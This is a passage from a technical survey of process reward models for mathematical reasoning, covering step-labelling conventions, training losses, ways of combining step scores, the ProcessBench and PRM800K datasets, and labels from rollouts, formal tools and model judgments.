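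Setlur and colleagues tested progress labels on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Beam search with a trained progress scorer was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick among finished solutions, and reinforcement learning with the scorer improved accuracy by over 6%. Both gains are relative to an outcome reward model, so they do not show that progress labels beat validity labels.

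In practice, a progress label needs special cases. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels a step by comparing its success rate with that of the text before it. This comparison is impossible for the first step, or when the earlier text never led to success, so in those cases the method requires a success rate of at least 0.5. The harmless first step of the remainder solution would get a negative label under that rule.

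Validity is the only step label that is still defined when nobody can check the final answer. Without a verdict on outcomes, there is no success rate to estimate, nor any change in it. For an unformalised proof, a developer could define success as reaching a complete and valid proof, but recognising one requires judging the validity of every step, which is what the PRM was meant to do.

Validity still needs a precise rule, especially outside mathematics. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, counts a step as good if it is correct, fits the steps before it, takes a reasonable direction and is easy to verify from common knowledge or a simple calculation. A correct step that takes great effort to verify counts as bad. This rule favours solutions that people can follow, but a low score does not always indicate a mistake.

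### Steps that follow a mistake

If one step gives x = 2 where x should be 3, the next step may apply correct algebra to the wrong number. Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether such steps are correct, so their annotators mark only the first error. Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first error, which kept the cost down. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a stricter convention that marks every step after the first error as incorrect, and Kim and Yun applied the same convention to Lean tactics.

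Neither convention suits step 4 of the remainder solution, which is true and corrects the earlier mistake. Stopping at the first error leaves the step unlabelled, and the stricter convention labels it wrong. *Beyond the First Error*, by Yang, He and colleagues, criticises existing labelling methods on these grounds, because the long solutions that reasoning models write often contain correct steps after a mistake. A PRM for such text needs labels on the later steps and a rule that counts corrections as good, like the one in *VersaPRM*.

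### The loss

Training turns the labels into a loss, a number that falls as the PRM's predictions improve. Let $y_t$ be 1 if step t is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r_t$ be the PRM's predicted probability that it is correct, given the problem and everything up to that step. The usual choice is cross-entropy, summed over the T steps:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ y_t \log r_t + (1 - y_t) \log (1 - r_t) \right]$$

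The loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. Lambert explains that the loss applies only at the token that ends a step, and the software masks all other tokens. The formula also accepts fractions, so $y_t$ can be a soft label such as 0.55.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, which presents a way to train a PRM without human labels, write the objective in terms of the first error. Let τ be the problem with its solution, $c_t$ the correctness of step t, and j the position of the first error, with j = T + 1 if there is none. The PRM assigns position j the log-probability

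$$\log p_\theta(j \mid \tau) = \mathbb{1}[j \le T] \, \log r_\theta(c_j = 0 \mid \tau_{\le j}) + \sum_{t<j} \log r_\theta(c_t = 1 \mid \tau_{\le t})$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j \le T]$ is 1 if the solution contains an error and 0 otherwise. Supervised training raises this quantity for the labelled position. Take five steps that the PRM scores at 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90. The probability that the first error is in step 3 is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or 0.34. The probability of no error is the product of all five scores, 0.44. The six possible positions, counting "no error", have probabilities that add up to 1.

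If the labels stop at the first error, cross-entropy is exactly the negative of this log-probability. The two objectives differ only if the labels continue past that error. Suppose step 3 is the first error in the five-step solution. The loss through step 3 is 1.07. Marking steps 4 and 5 wrong as well adds 5.30, because the PRM had scored both highly, so most of the loss then comes from two steps that may be sound in themselves.

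### PRM800K's three classes

Many PRMs learn from PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected from people. It has three classes:

- **Neutral** steps are correct, reasonable and appropriate, and any computation in them is easy to check.
- **Positive** steps meet the same conditions and also move the solution forward.
- **Negative** steps are all the rest.

These classes reflect both whether a step is valid and whether a person thinks it makes progress. Restating the question, as in step 1 of the remainder solution, would be labelled neutral. As with *VersaPRM*, a negative label does not always mean an error, since a correct computation that is hard to check is also labelled negative.

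A PRM can predict all three classes, using the negative log-probability of the labelled class as its loss, but the developer must still decide how to count neutral steps when scoring. Lightman and colleagues counted them as positive, and so did Zheng and colleagues when they trained a PRM on the same data. A developer who wants to measure progress rather than validity would have to count them as negative.

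### A bare score or a written judgment

A classifier PRM reads the solution once and outputs a number for each step. Gadetsky and colleagues insert a special marker after every step. A small two-layer network reads the language model's internal state at each marker and computes the probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues instead keep the language model's ordinary output and train it to predict the verdict as a single token. *StepWiser* (2025) groups the two designs together because neither gives a justification.

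A generative PRM writes its judgment as text, and the most useful kind explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one version that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and another that first writes an explanation. Both learn from example judgments by ordinary next-token prediction. Writing the explanation first lets the model redo a calculation or test a claimed identity before giving its verdict.

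Zheng and colleagues' results, which use the F1 score explained below, provide some evidence for this. Their classifier PRM, with 7 billion parameters, scored 56.5. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model that they merely prompted to criticise the solutions, scored 71.5, but it was more than four times the size and its score came from a majority vote over eight critiques. The model they had built the classifier from scored only 19.9 when prompted, with the same voting. Writing out reasons therefore doesn't make up for being unable to judge a step, and a small model may gain more from labelled examples.

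The main drawback of a generative PRM is the extra compute it needs. A classifier scores 64 solutions by reading each one once, while a generative PRM must also write an explanation for every step. The explanations help an auditor see which claim the PRM marked as wrong, though a plausible explanation does not guarantee a sound verdict.

### Combining step scores

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. The table applies four rules to the five-step solution above and to a fifteen-step solution in which every step scores 0.95.

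| Rule | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.95, 0.90 | Fifteen steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The product rates the two solutions almost equally, although no step in the longer one scores below any step in the shorter one. With two more steps at 0.95, the longer solution would fall to 0.42 and rank below the shorter one. Splitting each of its fifteen steps in two, with each half scored 0.95, would reduce its product to 0.21 even though the text would be the same. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) notes that this length bias is well established for products of probabilities.

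The penalty on longer solutions can be justified. If each score is the true probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product is the true probability that the whole solution is correct, and a longer solution has more chances to go wrong. The penalty is too large when a PRM's scores are too low. If steps scored at 0.95 are in fact correct 99.9% of the time, fifteen of them are all correct about 98.5% of the time, but the product of their scores is only 0.46.

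Scoring a solution by its lowest step score fits the idea that a proof is only as good as its weakest step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum for this reason, even though the ordinary average did slightly better in its tests. But the minimum penalizes longer solutions when scores are noisy. If a PRM mistakenly gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, a correct five-step solution has a 23% chance of containing at least one low score, and a correct fifteen-step solution has a 54% chance.

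*Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean, which takes the T-th root of the product and so removes the direct effect of length. But a long solution can still score well despite a bad step. Fourteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.10 have a geometric mean of 0.82, only slightly below the 0.85 of the five-step solution.

Using the last score makes sense if the PRM predicts the chance of success, since the final prediction takes the whole solution into account. If the PRM was trained on validity, the last score leaves out the doubt about step 3. The choice is especially odd if the labels stopped at the first error, because the PRM was then never trained on labelled steps that came after a mistake. Even so, Gadetsky and colleagues found that the last score did marginally better than the product.

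In practice, the differences between rules for combining step scores can be small. Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, using either the product or the minimum of the step scores and counting neutral steps as either positive or negative. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the problems, a difference of four problems. No rule can correct a bias in the step scores. Length tends to influence PRM scores, so *CoLD* (2025) trains a second model to estimate this effect and subtracts it.

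### Training the product itself

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, keep the product but train it as a prediction about the whole solution. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), predicts h(t), the probability that step t puts the solution into a wrong state, given that no earlier step has done so. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The score of a solution is the probability of never entering one:

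$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left( 1 - h(t) \right)$$

The loss for a solution with the right answer is −log S(T). For a solution with a wrong answer, the loss is −log(1 − S(T)) plus the negative log-probability that the wrong state began at the labelled step. The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the step rewards add up to log S(T).

This addresses the length problem because S(T) is meant to be the chance that the solution is right, whether it has five steps or fifteen. A long solution should get 0.46 only if solutions like it succeed 46% of the time. However, the loss terms for right answers and for the position of the error are the same as in the first-error likelihood. Only −log(1 − S(T)) is new, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

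Zhang and colleagues used reward models to select one of 128 answers to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, the selected answer was correct 56.6% of the time for a CRM and 54.6% for an ordinary PRM. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50.6% and 47.6%. On a second test set, GSM-Plus, the smaller CRM scored 2.0 points higher than the ordinary PRM of the same size, and the larger CRM scored 0.4 points lower. The ordinary PRM ranked answers by their minimum step score and the CRM by the product of their step scores, so these results do not separate the effect of the loss from that of the scoring rule.

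They also ranked answers to different questions in a single list, which tests more directly whether scores are comparable. On a measure where 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, CRM did modestly better than the ordinary PRM, scoring 0.850 against 0.845 on GSM-Plus and 0.801 against 0.781 on MATH500.

CRM needs step labels. When Zhang and colleagues removed the term for the position of the error, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. Using a tenth of the position labels raised it to 47.6%. CRM also needs labels for whether each final answer is right, and it assumes that a solution that reaches the right answer was never in a wrong state, even if it contains mistakes. Its scores therefore reflect whether a solution reaches the right answer, not whether its steps are valid.

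### How ProcessBench grades a PRM

ProcessBench tests for validity. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to Olympiad-level mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The benchmark has 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models, half with the right final answer and half with a wrong one.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed a qualifying test. They also saw reference solutions, because they hesitated over unfamiliar problems without them. They had to mark the first step with a mathematical, logical or conceptual error, or with a gap in justification that affected the solution's validity. Three annotators judged each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. When no three of the five agreed, Zheng and colleagues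 discarded the solution, which accounts for the 30% mentioned earlier. They also discarded the few solutions (under 1%) in which the annotators had found no error although the final answer was wrong.

Annotators disagreed more on harder problems. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 95.9% of the error-free ones in GSM8K, but on only 47.8% of the faulty ones in Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include many to the hardest problems. ProcessBench therefore measures how well a PRM finds errors that experts can agree on.

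The annotations also show that a right final answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning, especially on harder problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error in GSM8K, 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH, the hardest set. If Omni-MATH solutions were labelled by final answer alone, about half of those marked correct would contain an error.

A PRM's grade combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the exact position of the first error, and b the share of error-free solutions that it accepts in full. The score is their harmonic mean:

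$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of errors a PRM locates and the percentage of error-free solutions it accepts, so it stays close to the lower of the two. On GSM8K, Math-Shepherd, an early PRM trained on rollout labels, located 32.4% of the errors and accepted 91.7% of the error-free solutions. Its F1 is therefore 47.9, while the ordinary average is 62.1. A PRM that accepts everything has an F1 of 0, although its ordinary average would be 50. A flag one step too early or too late counts as a missed error.

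The result also depends on the threshold used to turn a PRM's scores into verdicts for the benchmark. The five-step solution above passes in full at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 step 3 counts as an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5, while for some PRMs Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 on GSM8K and applied it to all four sets. Two published scores are comparable only if the thresholds were set in the same way.

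A verifier can also score lower on a benchmark because its labelling rule differs from the benchmark's. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to flag the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. ProcessBench counts such a gap as an error only when it affects the solution's validity. Over three successive points in training, the number of solutions in which the verifier flagged a step before the annotated error rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in rules explains most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but nobody has checked the early flags to test this.

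A PRM with a higher F1 does not necessarily choose better among finished answers. On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 56.5, and another PRM, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, had 26.6. Gadetsky and colleagues used both PRMs to pick one of eight answers to each problem in three mathematics test sets. The classifier picked a correct answer 60.4% of the time, and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B did so 60.0% of the time.

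## Step labels from people, known answers and formal tools

ProcessBench needed three to five experts for each solution. That is practical for a test set, but hardly for the hundreds of thousands of steps used to train a PRM. Developers can get cheaper labels that are still better grounded than a model's judgment by paying trained labellers to read each step, using problems with known answers, or running formal tools on the steps those tools can parse. These methods produce different kinds of errors.

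### Human labels and PRM800K

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics. According to Lightman and colleagues, both methods led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but process supervision needed less data. Process supervision also reduced the number of right answers that rested on wrong reasoning.

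In 2023 Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH set) and far more labels. At first, labellers for their dataset, PRM800K, judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This worked badly because many of the alternatives were repetitive, and solutions often went through long runs of sensible steps that led nowhere. Only about 5% of the labels come from this phase. For the rest, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first bad step.

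Labels on obvious mistakes teach a PRM little, so Lightman and colleagues looked for wrong but convincing solutions. In each of ten rounds, the policy wrote many solutions to every problem and the current best PRM ranked them. Labellers then received the highest-ranked solutions with a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, unless the automatic grading of the answer was wrong. After each round, the team retrained the PRM on all the new labels.

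Such mistakes can be so subtle that even the finished PRM failed to detect one in a solution to the following problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes and five favourable ones, one for each colour, and answers 1/6. But when Bob chooses, his bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved, and returning either one makes the contents match. There are therefore ten favourable outcomes, and the answer is 1/3.

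Because of this selection, only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions reach the right answer. Even so, 74.1% of their labelled steps are correct, because most wrong solutions begin with several good steps.

To control quality, researchers marked the wrong steps in some solutions. Labellers had to judge 30 of these before they could start, and the project admitted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Each later round included another 10 to 20 test problems, and the project dropped labellers whose accuracy fell too far. Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem, but not a worked solution. They produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after the team removed the test questions and the steps that labellers could not judge.

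The PRM trained on these labels solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems. An outcome reward model choosing among the same solutions did only slightly better than a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. The PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest problems, the outcome model got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly.

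This was not a clean comparison, because the outcome model had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the large PRM took the place of the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with one of three kinds of label:

- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first error;
- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution;
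- an automatic check of the final answer.

Step verdicts worked best at every training set size. Whole-solution verdicts came second and answer checks last. The gap between whole-solution verdicts and answer checks suggests that outcome supervision suffers partly because answer checks accept solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the large PRM can reject. Step verdicts from the same PRM did better still, so marking where the error occurred also helped.

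Lightman and colleagues used the same set-up to estimate how much it helps to select convincing wrong answers for labelling. One label on a selected solution was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones. They also tried retraining the selecting model between rounds, as they had in the real data collection. This made the simulations unstable and brought no improvement, and they could not find out why.

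Their results also fit those of Uesato and colleagues. In the second experiment, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step labels gained an advantage as the number of labels grew.

The 78.2% is now out of date as a measure of what models can do. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *SCAN*, a study of errors in step labels, that an open model with 7 billion parameters solves 83.6% of MATH problems in a single attempt. Researchers still use PRM800K, mainly as the human standard against which they compare cheaper labels.

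### Labels from known answers

If a problem has a known answer, a developer can label steps with rollouts instead of asking anyone to read them. The method became known through Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023. With k rollouts from step t, the success rate is

$$c_t = \frac{\text{rollouts from step } t \text{ that reach the known answer}}{k}$$

Math-Shepherd uses hard labels, which mark a step as correct if $c_t$ is above zero. With eight rollouts per step, a 16-step solution needs 128 rollouts.

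*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which reduces the computation needed to label steps. It finds the first error by binary search, repeatedly halving the part of the solution where the error could be. If the first error in a 16-step solution is in step 11, binary search finds it in four checks, while checking each step in order takes 11.

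1. From step 8, some rollouts succeed, so the error must come later.
2. From step 12, none succeed, so the error is in steps 9 to 12.
3. From step 10, some succeed, so the error is in step 11 or 12.
4. From step 11, none succeed, so step 11 is the first error.

Four checks of eight rollouts each take 32 rollouts, a quarter of the original number. In general, with k rollouts per check, finding the first error in M steps takes about k log₂ M rollouts instead of kM.

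OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts from every check, since those that end in a wrong answer are new solutions with errors to find. To decide which rollout r to search next, it gives each one a score based on the partial solution s from which it started:

$$Q(s, r) = \alpha^{1 - c(s)} \, \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L}$$

Here c(s) is the share of rollouts from s that succeeded and len(r) is the length of r in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500. A failed rollout of 500 tokens scores 0.84 if 90% of the rollouts from its starting point succeeded, and 0.48 if only 10% did. The method therefore favours short failures from positions where the policy usually succeeds, much as the PRM800K team favoured convincing wrong answers. A second term adds a bonus for positions the search has visited less often.

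With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels from OmegaPRM's tree search and 200,000 from plain rollouts. Ding and colleagues nevertheless went back to plain rollouts. They found tree search slow for large datasets because each search depends on the results of earlier ones, which makes it hard to run many at once.

OmegaPRM's best-known result is a rise in Gemini Pro's score on MATH500, the same 500 test problems, from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that rise came from taking a plain majority vote over 64 answers, which scored 67.2% without a PRM. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added the other 2.2 points. In the same test, a PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels stayed at 67.2%. With a second model, Gemma 2 27B, the plain vote scored 54.7% and the three PRMs scored between 57.2% and 58.2%. OmegaPRM's lead over human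 labels was therefore nine problems with Gemini Pro and five with Gemma. PRM800K was also at a disadvantage because its labels describe solutions by GPT-4, not by the models in the test.

### How rollouts mislabel steps

On hard problems, rollouts often mark a correct step wrong because the policy fails later in the solution. Suppose every step so far is correct, but the policy finishes the solution correctly only 2% of the time. The chance that all eight rollouts fail, which makes the method label the step wrong, is 0.98⁸, or 85%.

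Binary search can make this worse. If the first check, at step 8, fails for this reason, the search moves to steps 1 to 8 and never checks the second half. If the error is in step 13, the search then places the label at step 8 or earlier.

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by dropping every question that the policy got right in all 32 attempts or in none of them. But a question with a 2% success rate has a 48% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, so about half of such questions would pass the filter.

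The opposite error occurs when the policy repairs a mistake. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 3 + 481 = 484. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. If one of eight rollouts goes back and factors 481, it reaches 40, and the false step is labelled "correct". A PRM that Xie and colleagues trained on ordinary rollout labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100.

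More rollouts cannot fix both errors. A developer would need 149 rollouts to have a 95% chance of at least one success from the correct but difficult position above. With hard labels, the same 149 rollouts would also give a false step a 95% chance of passing if the policy repairs it only 2% of the time.

Two groups have measured how often rollout labels are wrong by comparing them with human labels. Ding and colleagues labeled the ProcessBench solutions using eight rollouts per step. The labels were wrong for 56.2% of the solutions when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the rollouts, and for 51.8% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on questions the model seldom solved. For Qwen, the stronger model, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, where it could repair the mistake. Llama's late labels were spread more evenly.

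Xie and colleagues compared rollout labels for single steps with PRM800K's human labels. Across seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the two agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Agreement was 65.5% for the smallest model and 63.1% for the largest. Size may not have helped because a stronger model fails less often after a correct step but also recovers more often from a wrong one.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared PRMs trained on rollout labels, human labels and a language model's judgments. Rollout labels did worst, which they attribute to noise and to the method's dependence on the policy. They then filtered 860,000 rollout-labelled samples, keeping the roughly 40% for which a language model put the first error in the same place. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on this smaller set did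 much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set. The three PRMs differed little when choosing among finished answers.

### Repairing rollout labels

Ding and colleagues try to remove the noise without a stronger model. They first measure the policy's self-confidence on each question, the share of its ordinary attempts that reach the right answer. They discard questions with low self-confidence because correct steps most often look wrong on those questions. For the remaining questions, they add solutions with right answers to the training set without any rollouts and label steps only in solutions with wrong answers. Each ten-step solution accepted unchecked saves 80 rollouts.

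They then soften the labels near the apparent error. If rollouts first fail completely at step 7, the true error may be a step or two earlier, because the policy could have repaired it for a while. Steps 5 and 6 therefore get a fractional label, while steps 1 to 4 count as correct. The fraction also allows for the policy's ability, with SC standing for self-confidence:

$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC}, \; 1\right)$$

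If three of eight rollouts from step 5 succeed and the policy solves the question 75% of the time, the label is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. If the policy solves the question only 37.5% of the time, the label is 1 because the step has not lowered the success rate.

In a test on ProcessBench data, the procedure reduced the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen. Some of the reduction comes from leaving out difficult questions. The full training set of 197,000 samples took 374.5 GPU hours, or about two days on one machine with eight GPUs.

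Xie and colleagues address the two errors separately. For every rollout that reaches the right answer, a language model judges whether a later step explicitly corrected the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure. In the example above, a rollout that went back and factored 481 would no longer support the claim that 481 is prime. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%, and a judge twice that size raised the best result to 71.0%.

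For their second repair, they train the PRM on the corrected labels, score every training step with it, and replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than 0.3. They then retrain and repeat with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. This works if the PRM has learned the general pattern from the good labels and its scores differ mainly from the bad ones. It cannot remove an error the PRM has learned. For example, if a false step has the label 1 and the PRM scores it 0.95, the label stays.

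On ProcessBench, ordinary rollout labels gave an F1 of 30.4, the first repair raised it to 44.3, and the second to 57.4. The gains were smaller when the PRMs were used to choose one of eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter policy. The unrepaired PRM picked a correct answer 71.5% of the time, which was worse than taking a single answer from the policy (72.7%). The first repair raised this to 74.7% and the second to 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote (75.8%).

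Ding and colleagues compared PRMs trained on labels from several sources, all built on versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table's columns for OlympiadBench, one of the harder parts of ProcessBench, give the two accuracies that make up its F1. The last column gives how often each PRM chose a correct answer from eight, averaged over four other test sets, where a majority vote scored 68.7%.

| Source of labels | ProcessBench F1 | OlympiadBench errors located | OlympiadBench error-free solutions accepted | Best of 8 |
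|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% | 68.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Repaired rollouts (SCAN) | 59.1 | 44.2% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| Rollouts confirmed by a stronger model | 73.5 | 55.7% | 85.5% | 70.1% |

Repaired rollout labels give a higher average F1 than human labels, but SCAN's lead comes from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench its F1 is 45.9, against 50.7 for PRM800K, because it rejects more than half of the error-free solutions. It may be too strict on hard problems because its training set left out hard questions. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels had the opposite fault and accepted almost everything. A developer who wants to use a PRM on difficult work should therefore check its accuracy on both flawed and error-free solutions to the hardest problems available, rather than its average F1.

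The paper's most striking result, a rise in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, uses the untrained, prompted model mentioned earlier as its baseline, not a PRM trained on ordinary rollouts. A fairer test used 100,000 samples in each arm and labels that a stronger model had also filtered. In that test, the repairs raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8.

Repairs of this kind don't help with solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they label such solutions as fully correct in their training set. In a small check of 60 errors, their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 misunderstood concepts.

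### Labels from formal tools

Formal tools avoid both errors of the rollout method because their verdicts do not depend on what a policy writes next. Kamoi and colleagues used two such tools to build FoVer-40K, a dataset of 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. They wanted to train PRMs on formal text and then use them on reasoning in ordinary language.

Half of the steps come from logic puzzles written in symbols, where a language model must prove or disprove a statement from a list of facts. The solver Z3 checks each step as described earlier for the SAT solver. The other half come from school-level word problems. A language model turns the problem's conditions into premises and a proposed answer into a theorem, then writes a proof for Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

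Isabelle normally stops at the first error, which would leave later steps without labels. Kamoi and colleagues avoid this with the keyword "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a step without proof. They put "sorry" on every step except one, run the check, and repeat for the next step. A check takes about three seconds, so 20,000 steps would take about 17 hours in a single process, or 25 minutes with the 40 parallel processes they used. Z3 finished its share in under ten minutes, and neither tool needs a GPU.

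Mistranslation does less harm here than when a developer wants to label a written proof, because the PRM receives the same formal premises that Isabelle checked. In one example from the dataset, the formal version of a question about someone's age adds calendar years to the age. The translation is nonsense, but the label on each step is still correct for the formal text.

Checking steps one at a time can miss circular proofs. Suppose a solution has to prove A and contains the steps "assume A" and then "therefore A". The second step follows from the first, but the proof is worthless because nothing justifies the assumption. Kamoi and colleagues left out logic problems whose proofs involve assumptions, including proofs by contradiction, so the training data for their PRMs lacks a common form of argument. They suggest adding a check of the whole solution to catch such cases.

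They trained two language models on the data and tested them on ProcessBench. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. They also used the PRMs to choose among seven answers to each problem from four mathematics sets.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Best of 7 before | Best of 7 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 77.3 | 53.0% | 54.7% |
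| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.9 | 85.8 | 64.8% | 66.2% |

Both models gained 9.9 points at telling correct steps from wrong ones, but only 1.7 and 1.4 points at choosing answers. The gains in choosing answers were also uneven, with Llama's result falling from 54.4% to 53.6% on MATH and Qwen's from 12.4% to 12.0% on a set of competition problems.

Part of the difference arises because the PRM's choice matters only when some of the seven answers are right and others are wrong. If, for example, all seven are right or all seven are wrong on three quarters of the problems, a PRM that picks a right answer 6 points more often on the remaining quarter raises the total by only 1.5 points.

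Kamoi and colleagues rank solutions by their lowest step score, which may also waste some of the improvement. In one example, a step shortens 5.444… to 5.44, which does no harm because the problem asks for a whole number. The trained Llama model scored that step 0.68, down from 1.00 before training. A wrong solution whose lowest score was 0.70 would have ranked above this one. Formal tools do not allow approximate equality, and the PRM seems to have learned that strictness along with the logic.

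Finally, the AUROC test rewards a PRM for rejecting a correct answer because of a false step, but the task of choosing among seven answers does not.

The results therefore support formal labels more strongly for finding mistakes than for picking answers. Even the AUROC gain may overstate what the models learned about logic, because the untrained models used for comparison had never practised marking steps. The benefit may also shrink as models improve. Training Qwen 3 4B, a newer and stronger model, raised its average over five other tests only from 86.5% to 87.2%.

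### When the target task has no known answer

Rollout labels require a known answer, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, and so do the methods for correcting them. For an unformalised proof or an open research question, the remaining options are labels from experts and labels carried over from other tasks.

Experts cost more where no exact verifier exists. The PRM800K labellers could see the final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. The team also used known answers to find convincing wrong solutions. Without known answers, a developer can still pick solutions that the PRM rates highly, but many will be correct, so the labels will reveal fewer of the PRM's mistakes. The 2.6-fold saving may therefore not apply to the tasks where expert time costs most.

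Labels carried over from easier or formal tasks are cheap, and some evidence suggests that PRMs trained on them remain useful on other tasks. Kamoi and colleagues tested theirs on three tasks very different from the training data, which involved working out when someone was free, tracking objects as people swap them, and sorting words. The average score rose from 74.0% to 80.0% for Llama and from 69.7% to 70.7% for Qwen. A PRM trained on PRM800K scored 67.1%, but it was built on a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, so the labels may not explain the lower score. Ding and colleagues used their mathematics PRM on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Choosing among eight answers, it was right 39.4% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a majority vote.

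All of these tests have answer keys and most of their questions are short, so they do not show how such a PRM would judge a long proof or a research plan. It makes sense to take most of the training labels from tasks where they are easy to collect and reliable, and to reserve the experts for labelling a gold sample from the target task.

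## Step labels from models' own judgments

When a task has no known answer and expert time is scarce, a developer can ask a language model whether each step is correct and use its verdicts as labels. Nothing outside the model confirms these labels. Some methods collect many verdicts on a step and use the majority, while others use the verdict to which the model assigns the highest probability. Both assume that a verdict is likely to be correct if the model gives it often or assigns it a high probability.

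### A vote on each step

*ScalePRM*, which first appeared in December 2025 under the name SPARK, labels each step by majority vote among repeated checks by a model. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution sixteen times without seeing the right answer, each time explaining its view of every step and marking the step correct or incorrect. The PRM had to learn from written judgments, so the training example for each solution was a check chosen at random from those that matched the majority on every step.

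One variant also uses sixteen checks but takes the vote only on whether the whole solution is right. In another, called critique-and-merge, the verifier revises a single check instead of taking a vote. It critiques its check for missed errors and false alarms, then merges the check and the critique into a corrected check.

The table gives the ProcessBench F1 of PRMs trained on each kind of label, with and without written explanations.

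| How the verifier made the labels | Verdicts only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Critique-and-merge | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Sixteen checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
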